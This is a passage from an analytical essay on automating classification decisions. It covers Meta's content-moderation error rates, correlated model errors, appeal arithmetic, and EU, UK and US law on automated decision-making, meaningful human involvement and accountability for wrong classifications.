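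Some evidence from outside the tests also points to better detection. Between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook, an estimate of how often users see it, fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement. But it had also begun to use AI to measure prevalence, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which could explain some of the fall. An earlier change in how reviewers worked and labelled samples had made the same figure for Instagram appear to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, a shift at least as large as the improvement on Facebook. If the models that remove posts and the models that measure prevalence miss the same violations, the published figure will improve whether or not users see fewer of them.

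### How both accounts can be true

Meta's figures are averages, while the employees complained mainly about particular languages and difficult cases. Suppose reviewers are wrong on 5% of all posts, and the model that replaces them is wrong on 4% of ordinary posts but 10% of posts in languages it handles badly.

| | Posts | Mistakes by reviewers | Mistakes by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posts | 950,000 | 47,500 | 38,000 |
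| Posts in badly handled languages | 50,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| All posts | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 43,000 |

The total number of mistakes falls by 14%, close to Meta's figure, while speakers of the badly handled languages suffer twice as many. Employees would also get a worse impression than the average user, because they often see cases that someone has escalated, and people rarely escalate correct decisions.

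The published precision figures could hide a similar gap. Spam made up 46% of Facebook's removals in the EU report. If that share held worldwide and 98% of spam removals were correct, an overall precision of 91% would mean that only 85% of the other removals were correct.

Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) warns against this kind of averaging. To estimate its total number of wrongful removals, Meta measures precision separately for areas such as spam and incitement, because applying spam's precision to incitement would "not be appropriate". Meta therefore has at least some of the figures that could help settle the dispute. But where an area has too few samples, it uses the precision of a broader one, so the estimate could still miss a high error rate in a small area.

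The error rate also depends on the denominator. Meta also says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of posts people made in a quarter. One removal in 11 could still be wrong, because the platforms leave most posts up. Even 0.01% of 200 billion posts would be 20 million mistakes.

Large gaps in accuracy between languages have occurred before. EFF cites documents leaked by former Meta employee Frances Haugen, according to which the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. Current models are newer and may do much better, but proving this requires good labels in each language. EFF also cites a 2025 Center for Democracy and Technology report that found inconsistent and inaccurate labels in datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies had hired too few annotators who spoke the languages.

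### A thousand reviewers and one model

Replacing people with a model also changes how mistakes are distributed. Suppose 10,000 harmless posts use a new slang phrase that sounds like a threat. If a thousand reviewers see ten posts each and have a 5% chance of misreading each post, they will remove about 500 and leave the rest up. If one model judges all 10,000 posts and has a 5% chance of misunderstanding the phrase, it will probably remove none, but it may remove them all. The expected number of mistakes is 500 in both cases, so a test of average accuracy could not distinguish the model from the reviewers.

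The difference is in how much the total can vary. If p is the chance of a mistake on each of n posts, and ρ is the correlation between the mistakes on any two posts, the standard deviation of the total is

√(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]).

For the 10,000 slang posts, this gives:

| Correlation (ρ) | Expected mistakes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 219 |
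| 0.1 | 500 | 690 |
| 1 | 500 | 2,179 |

Human reviewers' mistakes are not completely independent, because reviewers share training and written rules, and a bad instruction can mislead all of them. A model's mistakes on similar posts may not be perfectly correlated, because the rest of each post also affects its answer. But even a small correlation matters when one system handles thousands of similar posts. A platform could estimate the correlation by grouping audited posts by phrase, dialect or event and checking whether mistakes cluster. Sap and colleagues found one such cluster in hate-speech classifiers, which were biased against tweets by African Americans.

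Meta reported that a bug more than doubled its number of wrongful removals for "a very brief period" in late 2025. A thousand separate reviewers would be very unlikely to double their mistakes at the same time. Attackers can also exploit the use of a single model, because wording that gets past it in one place gets past it everywhere. Constantin reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts.

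Correlated errors also have an advantage, since engineers can correct the model once and restore all the affected posts together. A manager of a thousand reviewers would have to find and correct many unrelated habits. This advantage depends on how quickly someone notices the mistake and finds its cause. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes how the board, an independent body of 21 experts, uses individual cases to examine the design of Meta's automated systems. When a single model makes the decisions, one successful complaint may point to thousands of identical mistakes, so a platform should search for them instead of restoring only the one post.

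### The arithmetic of appeals

An appeal is a human or automated review that happens after the decision and only if the affected person asks for it. The share of wrongful removals that appeals correct is

chance of being told × chance of appealing × chance of winning.

Appeals correct a wrongful removal only if the person is told about it, appeals and wins. Suppose a platform tells 90% of the people whose posts it wrongly removes, 10% of those people appeal, and 60% of their appeals succeed. Appeals then correct 5.4% of the wrongful removals. Telling everyone would raise this only to 6%, while doubling the share who appeal would raise it to 10.8%.

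If 9% of Facebook's 23.8 million removals in the EU in the first half of 2025 were wrong, about 2.1 million posts were wrongly removed. Appeals would have restored about 116,000 of them and left about two million down. This is only a rough estimate, because the 9% comes from Meta's worldwide figure for 2026.

The published data on appeals look more encouraging, because many appeals succeed. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, or about 50 million decisions over two years. This percentage doesn't measure the overall error rate or the share of mistakes that appeals corrected. As with Medicare's refusals, the people who appeal are not a random sample.

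A reversal rate provides little information about a platform's mistakes, as a hypothetical example shows. Two platforms have each wrongly removed 90,000 posts. Both grant 70% of the appeals against those removals and reject every appeal against a correct removal.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 9,000 | 60,000 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 12,000 | 80,000 |
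| Successful appeals | 6,300 | 42,000 |
| Reversal rate | 30% | 30% |
| Share of mistakes corrected | 7% | 47% |

To tell which platform it resembles, a company would have to audit a random sample of removals, including those nobody appealed, and count how many of the wrongful removals it had reversed.

Each of the three factors can be low for a different reason. Users can see that a post has been removed, but may not notice when one is shown to fewer people. Facebook reduced the reach of about 10.2 million posts in the EU in the same six months, nearly nine million of them because of fact-checks. Many people who know about a removal won't bother to appeal over a single comment, though people who lose an account have much more reason to try.

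An appeal's chance of success depends on who or what reviews it. If the same model reviews the post again, it will probably repeat its mistake and reject the appeal. If the success rate in the first example fell from 60% to 10%, appeals would correct fewer than one mistake in 100. Using a different model would help if it had different weaknesses, and letting users supply facts that the first decision lacked would also help. Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that EU law requires people to supervise the complaints system as a whole, but not necessarily to examine each complaint.

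Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion under its rules on fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not ask for another review. Constantin describes the rejection as automated. If it was, that conflicts with Meta's statement that people make the final decision on such appeals, though she may have appealed before Meta published it. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

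Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the New York Times asked about. That is a fair defence of the new models' accuracy, but it does not explain why the appeals failed. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but recovered the accounts only after the newspaper intervened.

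An appeal can also succeed too late. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) describes how Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes on 17 October, at the height of a national day of action to encourage early voting. Meta first blamed an unusually high rate of activity, then said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. Neither explanation involves a language model misjudging what a post meant, so the case is better evidence about automated enforcement in general than about the loss of reviewers.

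During Brazil's presidential election the same month, a court ordered Meta to treat the two leading candidates equally. Meta replied with a list of measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts. Meta can evidently provide fast human review for a few important users.

### Mistakes that nobody appeals

Appeals mainly remedy false positives. Someone who posts a scam has no reason to appeal when the classifier allows it, and the people it deceives may not know that the platform assessed it.

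Users can report violating posts that moderation misses, a partial remedy that breast screening lacks for missed cancers. In the EU, if the platform leaves a reported post up, they can take the dispute to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about potentially violating posts that remain online, as well as removed posts and suspended accounts, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). But someone must first see the post and recognise the violation, which may never happen in a closed group whose members all approve of the post.

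A platform that learned only from appeals would see plenty of evidence of wrongful removals but very little of the violations it missed. Managers who wanted fewer complaints could raise the threshold for removal and let more violations through. Meta's prevalence estimates help correct this bias because they are based on samples rather than complaints.

### Sparing moderators and keeping human appeals

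Apart from speed and cost, the best argument for automating moderation is that the work can badly harm the people who do it. EFF, which is critical of automated moderation, counts protecting moderators as its main benefit. Moderators see material ranging "from whimsical to horrific", often for little pay and with devastating effects on their mental health. Harrison Dupré notes that critics have called Sama, which long supplied Meta's moderators in Africa, a sweatshop because of how it treated them.

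The benefit to moderators' health depends on which cases are automated. Of the 4.5 million EU removals that Facebook did not automate in early 2025, about 298,000, or 7%, fell under four of the most disturbing categories: child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity (about 87,000); graphic violence; suicide and self-injury; and dangerous organisations. This share is a rough guide, because moderators also review posts they leave up, and a long day of threats and abuse can be harmful too. Still, concern for moderators' health is a much stronger reason to automate those four categories than to automate nine-tenths of the work in every category.

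Automation also moves some of the harm from moderators to the people who label examples to train the models. EFF points out that these workers have to look at similar material. Their jobs are insecure too. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that Meta ended a contract in February 2026 and left more than 1,000 Kenyan annotators without work.

EFF accepts that companies will keep using automation and asks for safeguards. It wants companies to disclose when and how they use automation, and to audit it regularly for bias, especially in conflict zones and languages with little training data. It also wants users to be able to appeal and supply context, and human moderators to decide those appeals promptly. EFF says automated systems should help moderators, not replace them. That is hard to justify for spam, where human review would add delay and probably little accuracy, but EFF's case for human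 appeals is much stronger.

Cost is a weaker objection to human review of appeals than it may seem. Spending two minutes on each of the 165 million European appeals would have taken 5.5 million hours, or about 1,500 full-time reviewers over two years across all the platforms. Spending five minutes on each would have taken about 3,800 reviewers. Better notices would increase the number of appeals, spammers might flood the system, and small languages would need their own reviewers, but appeals are still a tiny part of the total volume.

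A human reviewer can also improve decisions on appeal even if the model is more accurate overall, because errors are likely to be more common among appealed cases. The reviewer in the earlier worked example catches 40% of errors and wrongly overturns 1% of correct answers. If 30% of appealed decisions are wrong, roughly the share that European platforms reverse, that reviewer would correct 12 mistakes in every 100 appeals and introduce fewer than one new one. Automation bias or time pressure would reduce the gain.

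Users need to know what the platform objected to before they can supply useful context. Camille Hanson knew that Meta had accused her of fraud and deception, but not which post or payment had caused the flag. If she had known, she could have sent evidence about it. A specific explanation would make justified appeals more likely to succeed, and might persuade some people with weak cases not to appeal.

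Meta trained its moderation models partly on human decisions on appeals, according to heise online. If the models also decide most appeals, Meta will have fewer new human decisions to train on.

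## Laws on decisions made without a person

Meta largely decides for itself which cases a person reviews, but European data protection law limits that freedom for decisions that seriously affect someone. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces this restriction to a French law of 1978 that barred courts from judging a person's behaviour solely by automated processing. An EU directive made the restriction general in 1995, and since May 2018 it has been Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

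### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 applies only to decisions about a person that are "based solely on automated processing" and have a legal or similarly significant effect on that person. Refusing a welfare benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention as examples of similarly significant effects.

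An organisation may make such a decision only in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it.
- The person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. So this right usually helps someone after the software has decided and does not involve a person in the original decision.

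The rule is stricter for decisions based on sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. The organisation then needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. This could apply to breast screening, because a mammogram is health data. A programme that lets software clear scans alone would need one of those two grounds if a "normal" result counts as a significant decision, which seems likely when it determines whether a woman gets further tests. Vara's certificate covers the software's safety and performance as a medical device and provides neither ground.

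Guidelines that EU regulators adopted in 2017 require human involvement in a decision to be meaningful rather than a token review. An organisation therefore can't avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions just by having an employee click a button.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million, the largest penalty under Article 22 so far, for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software suspended drivers it flagged for possible fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Even a temporary suspension counted as significant because the driver could not earn money through Uber while it lasted.

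The French regulator, the CNIL, worked on the Dutch case against Uber. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) reports a "complete absence of human intervention" in the driver suspensions. Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Both statements could be true if people reviewed accounts only after drivers complained. Uber has appealed, and the courts have not yet ruled.

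### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

Companies often make decisions using classifiers built by another company. In Germany, the credit agency SCHUFA calculates the probability that someone will repay a debt, and banks use that score when they decide on loans. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and argued that the bank had made the decision.

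The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", so it made no difference that bank staff might take part afterwards. The court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's step counted as a decision, the bank would have had to explain a score it did not understand, while the agency that understood it would have owed the applicant no explanation.

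The court also settled whether Article 22 is a prohibition or only a right to object. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, Article 22 is a prohibition in principle and applies even if nobody invokes it. This matters because few people would invoke a right against a decision they don't know software has made.

To tell whether it is making automated decisions under SCHUFA, a company that sells a classifier would need to know how its customers use the scores. A firm might sell the same suitability score to two employers, one of which rejects everyone below a cutoff while the other reads every application. The firm would be making automated decisions about the first employer's applicants but not the second's, even though it runs identical software for both.

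Following the scores in "almost all cases" is also ambiguous evidence, like the clinicians' signatures in Medicare's WISeR trial. A regulator would have to look at the bank's procedures to tell whether its staff followed the scores blindly.

### The right to an explanation

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in case C-203/22. The case arose after a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check.

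The organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A formula the person can't understand is not enough. The court suggested that it may be enough to show how different data would have changed the result, for example that the customer would have passed with one missed payment instead of three. If the organisation says that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to comply.

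The words "actually applied" are hard to satisfy when a language model makes the decision, because the reason the model writes may not be the real one. An organisation could test the reason by changing the fact it mentions and running the case again. If the model still rejects the application, the stated reason probably didn't decide the case.

### The proposal to loosen Article 22

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The proposal would keep the three exceptions but rewrite the article as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also let an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

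Supporters in industry call this a clarification. A person could make almost any lending decision, given enough time, so on a strict reading, automation is almost never "necessary" for a contract and the exception is nearly useless. Lenders that process applications in seconds would then depend on applicants' consent, which they can hardly refuse if there is no other way to apply.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Its concern seems justified about the contract exception. If an organisation no longer has to show that people couldn't do the work, it can replace them just to save money, as long as the decision concerns a contract. Those affected by the decision would keep the right to human intervention afterwards, but would have to ask for it.

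The change has met resistance among EU governments. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, was the first attempt at a common position. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the draft appears to drop the changes to Article 22. It does not bind the European Parliament, which must also agree to the proposal, and later negotiations could restore the changes. In October 2026, Rijo still described the original Article 22 as the law in force.

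### The UK: permission with safeguards

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and replaced it on 5 February 2026. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, organisations may automate most decisions that are significant without needing an exception. Decisions that use sensitive data are still banned unless there is either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority. Mammograms are sensitive data, so they raise much the same question in Britain as in the EU.

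The new Articles 22A to 22D require four safeguards for every significant decision that has no meaningful human involvement. The organisation must

- give the person information about the decision,
- let them make representations about it,
- let them obtain human intervention, and
- let them contest it.

The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), calls this a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted by Inside Privacy).

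In an invented example, an employer's software rejects 9,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 270 of those rejections (3%) are wrong. If a person reviews every rejection before it is final and catches 40% of the errors, like the reviewer in the earlier examples, 108 of the 270 go through to the next stage. If the employer relies on safeguards instead, 90% of rejected applicants learn about the automated decision, 10% of those ask for a review, and 60% of the justified challenges succeed, which corrects about 15 errors. Reviewing every rejection corrects about seven times as many errors but takes 9,000 reviews instead of 810.

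The UK's approach makes more sense when the software is accurate, because a routine reviewer can then introduce more errors than they remove. It also means organisations don't have to employ people just to click through decisions. But most mistakes remain unless many people challenge them, so the approach's success depends on clear notices and an easy way to object.

The Act also lets ministers declare, by regulation, whether a type of case has meaningful human involvement. Parliament must approve these regulations. Critics of the bill objected that this would let the government redefine a central concept without passing a new law.

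The Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. If an official could have intervened but never did, the decision would not count as entirely automated under this test, but it would under the one that applies to employers and banks.

### Meaningful human involvement

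The Act does not define "meaningful", though it requires organisations to consider how far a decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) supplies the detail. ADM is the regulator's abbreviation for automated decision-making. According to this draft guidance, the person involved should

- review the decision at a point where they can still affect the outcome,
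- be able to influence it,
- have the discretion and authority to change it,
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The person should review every decision, and the review has to come before the decision takes effect. The organisation should keep a record of how the person took part. Entering the data doesn't count, and neither does designing the system, because the designers finish long before anyone applies. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

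Spot checks don't meet the standard either, since the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. If a reviewer checked only the 1,000 least certain of 10,000 cases, as in the earlier example, the other 9,000 would be solely automated. The organisation could still work this way in the UK, but if the decisions were significant, it would have to give those 9,000 people the safeguards.

The five criteria cover whether a person took part in the decision, but not whether that improved the results. An organisation that meets them still needs to measure what share of its reviewers' overrides are right.

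The guidance excludes software that only applies a fixed rule that a person has set. For example, a shop's payment system makes no decision of its own when it rejects a type of card the shop doesn't accept. The distinction is reasonable, but an applicant who ticks the wrong box on a form about the right to work may be rejected without any of the four safeguards, although a person could correct the mistake in seconds.

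This guidance was still a draft in autumn 2026. The ICO consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May, and Hogan Lovells (2026) reported that the final version was due that summer. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The final text will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), so the criteria could still change.

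### Employers who thought people were deciding

The ICO published *Recruitment rewired*, a study of recruitment, on the same day as the draft. More than 30 employers spoke to the ICO voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. The main finding is that many employers were probably relying on solely automated decisions.

Most of them believed that their software only supported decisions. They told the regulator that hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and chose candidates by hand. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In its case study, the software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but reads only the green applications and some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats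 the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button to reject them.

Two people who apply for the same job can be in different legal positions when a manager weighs up the successful candidate's answers but software in effect rejects the other candidate.

The ICO's *Key findings* describes a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 places. At five minutes each, reading them all would take one person 833 hours, or about 21 weeks of full-time work. Reading only the top 500 would take about a week. An employer that bought the software to save those 20 weeks can't also have a person properly consider every application.

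These employers had not put the required safeguards in place because they didn't think they were making automated decisions. Their privacy notices often contained only general information about the tools or a link to another company's policy. Many had not fully assessed whether the results were biased. However, many already had ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision, which they could adapt. The regulator wrote to 16 organisations likely to be using automated decisions, and all of them committed to act on its recommendations, according to the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026).

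The study was not an audit and did not examine what happened to applicants, so it can't show how many suitable people lost a chance of a job. The employers were also not a random sample. Companies that volunteer to talk to a regulator may well be more careful than average. If so, the problem is worse at other companies.

The finding also means that official statistics probably undercount the use of automated decision-making. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an assessment of the draft's likely effects, cites a 2024 survey in which 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported using it. The assessment notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" and infers that the true figure is low because people remain involved. The recruitment study found that this label was often wrong.

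### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Data protection law regulates the organisation that makes a decision. The EU's AI Act also regulates the AI system and the company that develops it. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that filters job applications or assesses creditworthiness, and AI in many medical devices. Ordinary content moderation is not classed as high-risk.

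Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate for the system, the overseer must be able to

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret its output correctly,
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output, and
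- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Under a separate article, deployers must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to look at each case. One overseer could supervise a classifier that decides thousands of cases a day, provided they can understand it, intervene and stop it. Vara's monitoring system, which can return a site to full human reading, is closer to this kind of oversight than to the case-by-case involvement in the ICO's guidance. Article 14 makes an exception for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, where at least two qualified people must normally confirm each match before anyone acts on it.

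Article 14 is unusual among laws in naming automation bias, but about the bias, it only requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. It does not require anyone to measure how many of the machine's errors overseers catch. Green's objection that oversight policies expect people to do something they are often bad at therefore applies here too.

None of this is in force yet. The duties for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law published in July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready.

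For some systems, the delay will last beyond the new dates. Orrick notes that a stand-alone system already on the market by December 2027 falls under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. An employer could keep using an old recruitment tool for years without the protections of Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### The United States

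The US has no general federal law on automated decisions, but laws on particular subjects apply whether a person or a machine decides. For example, employers may not discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, and a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons. States have added their own rules, including those on refusals of medical care described earlier.

California's rules on automated decision-making technology are the closest to the European model. The state's privacy regulator completed them in July 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education or healthcare. Under a test close to the ICO's, a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change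 the decision.

A business covered by California's rules on automated decisions must tell people beforehand that it uses the technology, explain on request how it reached a decision, and usually let them opt out. It need not offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. An employer also need not offer one in hiring if it uses the technology only to assess how well someone could do the job, and the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

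Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in advance that it will use the tool. The law gives rejected candidates no right to a human review. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions and has prohibited them from using it in a way that discriminates.

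Colorado passed one of the broadest state laws on automated decisions in 2024. The original text would have required an employer that used AI in an important decision to explain an unfavourable result, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators then postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026, which gave them time to revise the law in that year's session. The 2024 text therefore may not match what Colorado's employers must do now.

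### One rejected application

Suppose the software in the ICO's example marks a graduate, one of the 10,000 applicants, red, and a manager rejects her without reading her answers. Under EU, UK and Californian rules, the manager's click would not count as real involvement, so the rejection would count as a decision made by software alone.

| Rules | May the software reject her alone? | What she can ask for |
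|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Only under an exception | Human intervention, a chance to contest the result, and an explanation |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Yes, unless it uses sensitive data without one of the permitted grounds | Information about the decision, human intervention, and a chance to contest the result |
| California, from January 2027 | Yes, after notice | An explanation, and an opt-out unless an exception applies |
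| New York City | Yes, if the tool has had a recent bias audit | No human review |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes, if trained staff oversee the tool | An explanation of the system's part in the decision |

The EU result is less certain than the table suggests. The employer would probably argue that it had so many applications that automatic sifting was necessary for entering into a contract. In their 2017 guidelines, EU regulators accept this argument for an employer that has tens of thousands of applicants and no other practical way to draw up a shortlist. An employer with 200 applicants could hardly make the same argument. From December 2027, an EU employer with a newly marketed tool would have to comply with both Article 22 and the AI Act.

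If the software had misread her degree, the right to an explanation would probably help her most. She could learn that the software had given her qualification no weight and ask a person to correct the error. If the error affected all groups equally, a bias audit might miss it. But an audit could show that the software marks down women in general, which she couldn't discover from her own rejection.

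A human review may also come too late to help her. Once the employer has filled all 100 places, she may not get an interview even if the reviewer agrees with her. The UK's Article 22C does not require an employer to keep a place open during a review, though ministers could add further safeguards by regulation.

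## Who answers for a wrong classification

Correcting a wrong classification no longer undoes the harm once an employer has filled its vacancies or a missed cancer has spread. Someone may still have to answer for the error by explaining the decision, taking the blame or paying for the damage. Each of these can happen without the others, as when an insurer pays a patient but nobody explains what went wrong. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for language models, criticizes writers for treating accountability as interchangeable with transparency, explainability or liability.

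A patient can ask a radiologist why she cleared a scan, though the radiologist may remember only that it looked normal. Software can leave a better record. If the operator has kept the image, the software version and the threshold, it can reproduce the score exactly, but the score comes without a reason. Coglianese (2023), in *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, argues that US agencies could satisfy administrative law without giving a reason for the score. An official who fines a food company for warm storage has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but doesn't have to explain how it works. Similarly, an agency could describe what its system is for and show that it performs at least as well as the old procedure. That would justify using the system without explaining to a particular person why it refused her. The EU's Court of Justice requires that explanation.

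Removing the human reviewer changes who is blamed for a wrong classification more than who pays for it. People tend to blame whoever made the decision, and without a reviewer they have to look to those who built the software, bought it or set its threshold. A hospital or its insurer usually pays for a radiologist's negligence anyway, but a patient who can't point to a careless radiologist has to prove a different kind of fault.

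### Who is to blame for one missed cancer?

Suppose a screening programme lets software clear the lowest-scoring 70% of scans, as in the Norwegian proposal. One woman's scan scores just below the threshold, so no radiologist sees it. Fourteen months later she finds a lump, and a radiologist who looks back at the scan can make out a small mass.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed for such a harm. On the usual view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour to control it. A programmer who writes every rule can work out what the rules will do, but a learning machine develops its own rules from examples, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in each new case. It would be unjust to blame them and pointless to blame the machine.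 Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

Matthias was writing about machines that may keep learning while in use. Screening software normally stays the same between updates, so its maker can learn a good deal about it by testing. The programme could therefore have predicted that the software would misjudge some scans, although nobody could have predicted that this woman's would be one of them. The Norwegian estimate is about 16 misjudged scans for every 100,000 women screened.

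Critics of Matthias build on this kind of foresight. Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), argues that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on how people choose to design and use a technology and assign responsibility for it, not on how complex it is. People could refuse to use a machine that nobody will answer for. *From Prediction to Public Accountability* similarly argues that a state providing public services cannot discharge its responsibility by pointing to a vendor's model, a general accuracy figure or an official who had no real power to disagree.

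The critics are right that the programme's managers must answer for the missed cancer. But the managers may have done nothing wrong if they checked the evidence, told women how their scans would be read and used the saved hours to find more cancers elsewhere. In that case, the woman has been harmed and nobody deserves blame, as can also happen when a careful radiologist overlooks a faint tumour. Matthias's conclusion can therefore be true in this case, though not because the machine learned its own rules. If the managers never asked how many cancers the software would miss, they are to blame however unpredictable the software was.

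The critics face a harder case when several people each did something slightly wrong. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish the providers of a model from those who build it into a product, those who deploy it and those who oversee it. For example, the maker might have tested too few scans from a new type of scanner, the hospital might have installed that scanner without telling the maker, and a regional manager might have raised the threshold to save time. Each could truthfully say that their mistake would have been harmless without the others. An organisation can reduce this problem by naming one person in advance who must approve the whole arrangement.

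### Blame for the person nearest the machine

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes how a person near an automated system can take the blame for its failure, even though that person had little control over what happened. She compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

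In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The example is imperfect because investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone and could probably have prevented the crash. But they also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its failure to guard against driver inattention.

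Nobody read the scan in the screening example, so no radiologist can be blamed for misreading it. The blame might still fall on the radiographer who took the image, or on a radiologist who is formally in charge of the site but can't change the threshold. The risk of blaming the wrong person is greater where the organisation keeps a reviewer in name only. A clinician who signs refusals for a contractor in Medicare's WISeR trial could be blamed for a recommendation that the contractor gave her no time to check.

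AI can also make a reviewer look more careless. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) told mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if they learned that an AI system had flagged it. That can be fair, because the radiologist had a warning, but it would be less fair if the same system had also raised hundreds of false alarms that week.

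### Two tests of human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for keeping people responsible without having them approve every decision. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons.

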